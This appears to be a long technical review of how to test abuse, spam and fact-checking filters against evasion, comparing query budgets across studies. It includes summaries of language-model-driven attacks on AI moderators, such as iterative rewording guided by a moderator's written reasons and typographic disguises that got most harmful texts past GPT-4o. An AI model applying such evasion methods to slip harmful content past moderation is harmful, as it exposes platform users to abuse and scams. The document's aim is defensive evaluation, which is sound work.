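People who post on the same platform can also learn from one another. They notice which words get posts removed, replace them, and copy the replacements that get through. Over time, a group may develop a vocabulary that its members understand but the filter doesn't catch. A newcomer who adopts it has sent no queries but benefits from the outcomes of perhaps thousands of other people's posts. A laboratory test with a surrogate model doesn't measure this kind of zero-query attack.

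Jian and colleagues collected 5,002 texts that people had posted on Chinese shopping, social and local-service platforms. The platforms' moderation had missed them, and other users had reported them later. Five professional moderators recorded what each text meant and how the poster had disguised it. The researchers sorted the texts by meaning and disguise into 47 categories, and found that a few patterns accounted for much of the original material. This fits the idea that posters copy one another, but one seller with many accounts could produce the same pattern. The study didn't trace who had used a wording first.

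Even without further rewording, seven leading language models missed an average of 38.4 percent of these texts. They did better on some established codes. They missed none of the original texts in one group promoting gambling sites, but missed 85.7 percent after the program reworded them. A filter that catches established codes may therefore still fail when the wording changes.

Retraining on a fixed set of examples helped little. Jian and colleagues trained three smaller models on 5,000 posts from a real platform, half of them harmful, and repeated the attack on each. The success rate fell from 92.2 to 89.1 percent for one model, hardly changed for the second, and rose from 90.6 to 92.5 percent for the third. Lowd and Meek's filters had recovered completely after retraining, but the spammers in that study kept using the same words, while Jian and colleagues' program kept adapting to the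 retrained models.

A code works only if its intended readers understand it. This is easy for a group that meets every day to harass someone, but difficult for the pill seller, whose customers are strangers. The operator's main problem is that a code may consist of ordinary words. If the sellers began to call their pills "tulip bulbs", a gardening forum could hardly block the phrase. In such cases, users' reports, the links in the posts and human moderators who know the community are more useful than a list of words.

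### Three studies with few attempts

Three studies from 2026 measured how often current systems fail when an attacker has only a few attempts per text. Yang and colleagues ran one, and Jian and colleagues ran another. In the third, *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues attacked systems that check claims against evidence from the web.

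| Study | Targets | Answer to each attempt | Attempts per text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethany and colleagues | three modern fact-checking systems | true or false | up to 10 | 20.0 to 40.3% |
| Jian and colleagues | seven leading language models | decision and written reason | a first version and 12 rounds of revision | 73.0 to 88.8%, average 80.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | ten moderation services and models | safe or unsafe | 1 | 83.3 to 100% |

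The rates aren't comparable, because the tasks, the texts and the definitions of success all differ. None of the studies models a penalty for flagged attempts. Bethany and colleagues limit the number of attempts because services restrict and charge for queries, but their attacker can fail nine times and make the tenth attempt under the same conditions as the first. Yang and colleagues cite account restrictions and human review as reasons to report results for so few attempts, but the attacker in their experiments never loses an account. Jian and colleagues' attacker also faces no penalty for a blocked text.

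### Ten attempts against fact-checking systems

Bethany and colleagues used 500 political statements that journalists had fact-checked. One language model reworded each statement, and a second revised the first one's instructions after each failure. A rewording counted as a success only if it changed the system's verdict, kept the statement's meaning and read naturally. The attack succeeded on 40.3 percent of statements against a system called Verifact, 30.4 percent against one called ICL, and 20.0 percent against Perplexity, a commercial search service. These appear to be standard attack success rates, which exclude statements that the system misjudged before the attack.

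The program succeeded on 97.0 percent of statements against an older system, ClaimBuster. This figure is misleading because Bethany and colleagues counted the answer "not enough information" as an error, so an attack could succeed by leaving the system unable to decide. An operator could send such cases to a reviewer instead of publishing them.

They also tested how much revising the instructions contributed. When the program used the same instructions for all ten attempts, it still succeeded on 14.6 to 35.9 percent of statements against the three modern systems. In that test, the system's answers only determined when the attack stopped, so these are best-of-ten rates for an attacker who learns nothing between attempts. Revising the instructions added between 4.4 and 10.2 percentage points. Even that gain overstates the value of the target's answers, because the second language model also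 saw whether each text had kept its meaning, which an attacker can check without querying the target.

Older attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug, need scores, so they had to use a surrogate. They succeeded on at most 3.9 percent of statements against the modern systems. A language model with fixed instructions succeeded far more often, so an operator who had tested only the older attacks would have wrongly thought the systems nearly immune to attackers without feedback.

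Under a strike system, an attacker who makes the ten attempts would lose accounts. Suppose every attempt is a post and every failure is flagged. Against Perplexity, about 80 of 100 statements fail ten times each, and 20 succeed. That is 40 flagged posts for each success, or nearly six accounts at seven strikes each, not counting the failures that precede a success. Against Verifact, the same calculation gives 15 flagged posts, or about two accounts. The attacker could avoid some of these flags by not posting texts that fail the private checks.

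Nobody checked by hand whether the successful texts had kept their meaning. GPT-4o both wrote them and judged whether the central claim was unchanged, although the texts also had to pass two other similarity checks. This matters for fact-checking, because a slightly weaker claim may deserve a different verdict.

As a defence, Bethany and colleagues had a language model simplify each text before the system checked it. This reduced the success rates to 20.8 percent for Verifact, 10.6 percent for ICL and 10.4 percent for Perplexity. They appear to have simplified texts written for the unprotected systems, so an attacker who knows about the defence might do better. An operator would also have to check whether simplification causes errors on ordinary texts.

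### Twelve rounds with written reasons

The attacker in Jian and colleagues' experiments receives much more information than someone who posts on a forum. The moderating model returns its decision and a short explanation, and the attack program uses both to improve its approach. The program works on groups of up to 25 similar texts. With a first version and 12 revisions of each text, a full group could require 325 submissions. If half of them were flagged, the attacker would use up 24 accounts at seven strikes each.

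The average of 80.3 percent includes texts that the models would have missed without rewording, which made up 38.4 percent of the total. The attack success rate excludes these texts, so it is at least (80.3 − 38.4) / 61.6, or 68 percent. It is higher if the models caught some of them after rewording.

The program also relied on a language model to judge whether the harmful meaning was still recognisable. In a check of 438 texts that had passed moderation, people recognised the harmful meaning in 83.8 percent of those the model had called recognisable and in 77 percent of those it had rejected. Jian and colleagues conclude that their rates are conservative lower bounds. However, the true rate could be well below the reported 80.3 percent. If 83.8 percent of the counted successes are genuine, they make up only 67 percent of all texts. Adding 77 percent of the uncounted texts would bring the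 total to about 82 percent, but only if all of those texts had also passed moderation.

The attack's success also depends heavily on the language model that does the rewording. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main program succeeded on 73.0 percent of texts. When Qwen3-32B did the rewording instead, the rate was 39.9 percent, barely above the 37.1 percent that Gemini missed without any rewording. With GPT-5.5, which mostly refused or produced harmless texts, the rate was 12.3 percent. A low success rate may therefore mean that the operator chose a weak model for the rewording.

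### One to three attempts with typographic changes

Yang and colleagues' attack changes how a text looks, so that people recognise a harmful message that the moderator does not detect. The researchers first had 120 people compare texts in 108 typographic styles, and kept the 21 styles that made the message easiest to recognise. They then showed texts in those styles to another 250 people, and kept the ten in which at least 80 percent of readers found the message. The attack program tries these ten styles in a fixed order.

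With one attempt, the attack used the style that 92 percent of readers had recognised. GPT-4o had flagged between 89 and 100 percent of the original texts, depending on the category, but flagged at most 4.4 percent of the altered ones. Azure's service caught the most altered texts in most categories, but no more than 16.7 percent in any of them. With up to three attempts, more than 99 percent of the texts got past the moderators.

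Although Yang and colleagues describe the attempts as queries, the one-attempt result comes from a zero-query attack. Readers' answers determined the order of the styles, so the attacker needed nothing from the target. The result for three attempts is a best-of-three rate, because the program uses the moderator's answer only to decide whether to stop. An operator who relied on strikes or on detecting repeated probing would therefore be unlikely to stop this attack.

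The experiments used commercial APIs and downloadable models, without any platform's account checks or human reviewers. The harmful messages in the main tests were at most ten words long. The readers also knew they were looking for harmful content, so people scrolling through a forum would probably notice it less often. When similar readers saw only harmless texts, about 3 percent of their answers wrongly reported something harmful, so guessing explains little of the high recognition rate.

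The attack also needs formatting that the platform supports. Even without one important formatting option, the program still got nearly all texts through in three attempts, using styles that at least 84 percent of readers recognised. Accepting only plain text would rule out more of the styles. A forum that wants to keep its formatting could give the moderator both the text and an image of the post as readers see it.

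## What real attackers do and which query budget a test should use

There is little public evidence of how attackers prepare their texts outside the laboratory. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, collected some with the help of practitioners, one of them at Meta. They argue that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tricks and guesswork, while researchers concentrate on attacks that calculate the best change from a model's gradients. Even if they are right, attackers may still make many queries, because someone can try 200 versions of a post without calculating any gradients.

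### Evidence from Facebook, a phishing detector and a contest

At Facebook, a spam post has to get past four layers of checks, which look in turn for automated behaviour, fake or hijacked accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content. The classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the fourth layer. The first layer blocks programs that send many queries in a short time. A blocked sender can't tell which layer blocked the post, and may get different results for the same post. If the account check is suspicious but inconclusive, the system can lower the account's posting limit.

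This case shows why a hard label from a large platform is less informative than one in an experiment. However, it describes Facebook's defences rather than its attackers, and it gives no figures for how many posts get through. A small site such as a gardening forum may have only the last layer and a volunteer moderator.

To find out what attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues studied data from a security company whose detector checks screenshots of web pages for phishing. In July 2022, the detector gave an uncertain result for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these and stopped when they had found 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The other 4,500 looked unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo. In the 100 suspicious pages, phishers had mostly blurred, cropped or restyled logos and company names, as they have done for decades.

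The sample comes from one company and one month, and it leaves out pages that the detector confidently accepted, which would include the most successful evasions. Nobody can tell from a blurred logo whether the phisher guessed or tested 50 versions first. Testing would have been slow, because it meant subscribing to the company's product, opening the page and waiting to see whether it appeared on a blocklist. In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

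Their third case is a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Contestants received scores and could submit as often as they liked, but the ranking favoured those who used fewer queries. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, a team of two, averaged 32 queries per page but took until the last of the 42 days. A single contestant finished third in 12 days with 608 queries. The winners spent part of their time waiting to see how others did, so the difference in work was probably smaller than the difference in days. Still, an attacker who isn't being ranked might prefer the faster method, even though it uses more queries. Of the 88 research papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave any cost in money, and none included human labour.

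More recent work hasn't added much direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues for it. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker could run much the same search on Google's file-type detector without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best. The 5,002 disguised posts that Jian and colleagues collected show what people write on real platforms, but not how many attempts came before each post.

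### Spammers' trial and error around 2004

Boing Boing's *Spam ecosystem breeding hardier UCE* (2003) reported that email spammers were obtaining the filters their opponents used and adjusting their messages in response, which amounts to testing on an offline copy. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, expected them to send more variants of each message as well. The article gives no data on how many spammers did either.

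Graham-Cumming demonstrated a more systematic method at the MIT Spam Conference in 2004. According to Slashdot's summary of a BBC report, *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time with different random words added. He then trained a second filter on the messages that got through, to learn which words had helped. Without this feedback, random words rarely worked. Their success rate was 0.04 percent according to 150sec, which would be four messages in 10,000. With feedback, he found single words that could get the message past his filter, including "Berkshire" and "wireless".

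Those words worked because they were common in his own legitimate mail. Slashdot's readers objected that a spammer would have to repeat the experiment for every recipient, and that a filter that kept learning would soon recognise the repeated advertisement. One reader replied that a spammer could spread the tests over everyone at a company with a shared filter. With 500 employees, 10,000 tests would be 20 per mailbox.

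In a discussion after the talk, Graham-Cumming (2004, *spam classification breaker*) described a version of the attack that needs no queries. He took uncommon words from web pages where his email address appeared, and about 40 percent of them were strong signs of legitimate mail to his filter. This was less effective than querying the filter, but he considered it practical. A zero-query attacker may therefore have data about a particular recipient that public spam collections don't contain.

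Cost limits such personal attacks. Another participant in *spam classification breaker* had occasionally seen spam disguised as replies to the recipient's mailing list posts. Such messages were likely to get through, but they cost far more per recipient than sending one message to millions of people, and they made poor sales pitches.

Graham-Cumming was a filter developer, not a spammer, so his experiment shows that this kind of attack was possible but not how common it was. Organised attackers do seem to have the resources for it, however. In 2011, Stein and colleagues described Facebook's attackers as well funded, with skilled full-time staff.

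According to an article republished by the news site HITB, most spammers create accounts in bulk and can compare the banned ones with the survivors. This comparison amounts to a series of queries that test accounts rather than wording.

### What companies let outsiders submit

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do with their systems. The table compares the number of queries the respondents allowed with the number that 11 published black-box attacks on image classifiers needed.

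| Queries allowed | Share of participants | Attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Few companies set their query limit at the number most of the attacks needed. Systems with higher limits or no limit are also exposed, so an attack with 1,000 queries would be possible on roughly a quarter of the systems.

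The 36.5 percent in the first row don't all fit the zero-query assumption, because outsiders who can't submit anything can't make a final submission either. Only 7.4 percent of participants said that outsiders could submit inputs but had no access to the outputs, the model or the training data, which is the situation of a spammer who never learns what happened to a message.

The survey covers AI systems in fields ranging from healthcare to cars, and only 13.7 percent of participants worked for cybersecurity companies. A forum has to allow some queries because its users need to post. The answers also describe only the access that participants knew about, and most came from Europe and North America.

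Grosse and colleagues recommend that researchers study attacks with fewer than 100 queries and attacks that use a surrogate model trained on different data than the target. They also warn against relying on query limits in a security assessment, because a company can easily change them.

### Tests modelled on real attackers

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one that built the 2019 stateful detector, make a similar case for text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible*. They argue that researchers who claim to study security should test security tasks such as spam and hate speech instead of film reviews. The attacker should see only the target's decisions, since a forum doesn't show posters its scores. The attack should aim to get the message through with few queries and little computing time, as a real attacker would. Small changes and good grammar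 matter less, because a person sending insults doesn't care whether the text looks altered as long as the victim understands it.

They therefore assembled Advbench, ten datasets covering misinformation, fake reviews, toxic posts, spam and sensitive information. They also wrote a simple attack, ROCKET, which adds harmless words to a text and then randomly changes the spelling of more and more of its words until the target classifier lets it through. ROCKET's rules come from real users' posts, practitioners' experience, earlier papers and competitions, and partly from the researchers' own intuition.

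The next table compares ROCKET with three older attacks on BERT. All four received only hard labels. The average number of queries is in brackets.

| Collection | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 0.2% (962) | 2.2% (4,336) | 0.0% (264) | 1.1% (60) |
| Enron (spam) | 0.1% (682) | 1.4% (2,955) | 0.0% (182) | 6.5% (57) |
| HSOL (toxic posts) | 10.4% (78) | 56.8% (139) | 85.4% (22) | 72.4% (19) |
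| Jigsaw (toxic posts) | 12.5% (202) | 40.4% (451) | 57.6% (46) | 64.2% (79) |

The results depended more on the task than on the attack. The filter appeared nearly immune on spam but useless on toxic posts, so results from either task alone would mislead an operator.

Human judges rated how well the altered texts preserved the harmful message, on a scale from 0 to 2. For toxic posts, ROCKET scored 1.98, DeepWordBug 1.03 and BERT-Attack 0.35. DeepWordBug's higher success rate on HSOL therefore includes many posts that had lost some or all of their message.

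ROCKET appears to use the target's answers only to decide when to stop. If so, an attacker could write the whole series of versions in advance, and the success rates are close to best-of-*K* rates. On a forum that closes accounts at the seventh strike, 19 queries would still use up about three accounts per text. Chen and colleagues did not include such a penalty and tested only one target model.

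### The case for testing with strong attackers

A test that imitates today's attackers may not predict how well a filter will withstand next year's. People who pay for evasion can switch to a better method as soon as their current one stops working, and if someone publishes a program, they don't have to do the research themselves. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine image-classifier defences accepted at a leading conference. Their developers had reported good results, but new attacks designed for these defences got around seven of them. The paper concludes that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

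A test with a strong attacker can also set an upper bound on how often weaker attackers succeed. If the best possible attack with full access to the filter succeeds on 40 percent of a set of texts, an attacker with less access who makes the same kinds of changes to the same texts can't do better. In practice, testers only know the result of the best attack they have tried, so the measured rate may be too low, as it was for the seven broken defences.

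The result also holds if attackers learn the operator's secrets. An employee may leak the model, or the operator may have built it on a public one. *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview of attacks on anti-abuse systems, describes attackers who probe a spam filter to build a copy, which they can use to prepare texts more efficiently. An operator who has measured only zero-query attacks doesn't know how much the filter's protection depends on keeping it secret.

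However, training a classifier on altered texts to protect against the strongest attacker may cause more errors on ordinary texts, as described earlier for images. If only a few attackers could ever mount the strong attack, these errors might harm honest users more than the protection helps them. On their conference poster, Apruzzese and colleagues defend measures that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

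The two kinds of test measure different things and can rank the same filters in opposite order, as happened with Lowd and Meek's filters. An operator choosing between two filters should therefore run both tests and give more weight to the one that fits the service.

### Matching the budget to the setting

The following budgets are starting points. They apply to each text, and "target" means the operator's own filter.

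| Setting | Queries to the target | Feedback | Attacker's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way bulk email | 0, with many final submissions | None during the mailing; clicks and sales afterwards | Public spam collections and ordinary public text |
| New forum account | 0 to 10 | Hard label, sometimes missing or misleading | The forum's published posts, but not its removed ones |
| Patient group with many accounts | 100 to 1,000 | Hard labels pooled across accounts | Published posts and the group's own removed posts |
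| Public API | 1,000 or more if the API is the target; 0 to 10 if a platform adds its own checks | Scores from the API, hard labels from the platform | Any texts, with the API's scores as labels |
| Offline copy | 0 to 10, with unlimited private tests | Full scores, and gradients if the parameters are available | The model itself, and possibly its training data |

A new forum account can make ten queries only if the operator is tolerant. If a moderator closes accounts after the first bad post, the budget is zero. The upper limit for a group comes from the hard-label attacks described earlier, which succeeded on most news items with 100 to 300 queries. Skilled people may need fewer. The contest winners used 32 per page, and *Raze to the ground* (2023) reports that 30 queries were enough to defeat research detectors of phishing pages.

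An operator should replace these numbers with its own where it can. From its records, it can work out how many bad posts an account usually makes before it is closed, and how often removed posts resemble each other. A forum that finds 40 versions of one threat in its removal log has evidence of a patient attacker, regardless of survey results from other companies.

### One abuse filter under three tests

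Suppose a forum wants to test its abuse filter with 500 abusive texts. All the numbers in this example are invented. The filter catches 450 of the texts unaltered and misses 50. The tester attacks it in three ways:

- **One submission:** the tester rewrites all 500 texts without contacting the filter, and submits each once.
- **Ten queries:** the tester submits the original text first, then up to nine altered versions, and stops when one passes. That version becomes the final submission from another account. If none passes, the tester gives up on the text.
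- **Offline copy:** the tester has an exact copy of the filter, tries up to 300 versions of each text in private, and submits only those that pass.

Afterwards, people who haven't seen the originals judge whether each text that passed is still recognisable as the same abuse.

| Result | One submission | Ten queries | Offline copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | 0 | 3,740 | 0 |
| Flagged queries | 0 | 3,528 | 0 |
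| Final submissions caught | 426 | 0 | 0 |
| Of the 450 caught texts, number that now pass | 36 | 162 | 405 |
| Number that pass with their message intact | 27 (6%) | 135 (30%) | 342 (76%) |
| All abusive texts published, compared with 50 before | 62 | 185 | 392 |

The last row includes the 50 texts that the filter originally missed. In the one-submission test, the tester couldn't know which texts these were and altered them too. Only 35 of them still passed with their message intact. In the other two tests, the tester saw that they passed and left them unchanged.

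If the forum mainly worries about people who post once and leave, the first column gives little reason to harden the filter against evasion. Rewriting adds only 12 abusive texts to the 50 that get through anyway. The forum would gain more by collecting examples of the abuse it already misses and retraining the filter on them.

The second column is a reason to act on accounts. For each success, the attacker makes about 26 flagged queries, enough to use up nearly four accounts at seven strikes each. Suppose the log shows that only 40 of the 135 successes came within the first three queries. If the forum closed accounts at the third strike, someone with a single account would then succeed with at most 9 percent of the texts instead of 30. A group could continue from other accounts, so the forum would also need to compare new posts with those it has recently rejected.

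Attacks prepared on an offline copy of the model succeed 76 percent of the time, so the risk depends on who could get a copy. If the forum uses a public model unchanged, anyone can get one, and the forum should train its own version or add a second filter. If the model is private, the 76 percent shows how much damage a leak could do. The forum might then restrict access to the model, prepare a replacement and send credible threats to a human reviewer even when the model gives them a low score.

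A forum that ran only the offline test might instead train the filter on altered texts straight away. Suppose this raised the share of harmless posts that the filter wrongly hides from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. With 20,000 harmless posts a day, it would hide 100 instead of 20. Those 80 extra mistakes a day may be worthwhile if attackers have a copy of the filter, but they are a lot to accept for stopping the 27 texts in the first column.

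### What a test report must state

A reader can only apply a success rate to another service if the report gives the conditions behind it. For the example above, these would be:

- **Total and flagged queries.** The counts should include failed attacks and any queries used earlier to build a surrogate or choose settings. A success rate after each query lets readers apply their own account limits.
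- **Final submissions per text.** The report should say whether one passing text counts as a success or every text counts separately, and whether the tester wrote all the versions before sending the first.
- **Data shared with the target.** Readers need to know whether the surrogate and the target learned from the same collection, started from the same pretrained model or used the same labels.
- **Human checks.** The report should give the number of judges and texts, the question they answered, and the success rate before and after removing texts that had lost their message. Judges should check for the same threat or offer, not just for any abuse or spam.

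For phishing pages, a human check should also test whether the page still deceives anyone. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* with two user studies and 470 participants, because earlier work had mostly tested such pages only on detectors. An equivalent check for the pill seller's post would show it to ordinary forum users and ask what it advertises and where they could buy the product.
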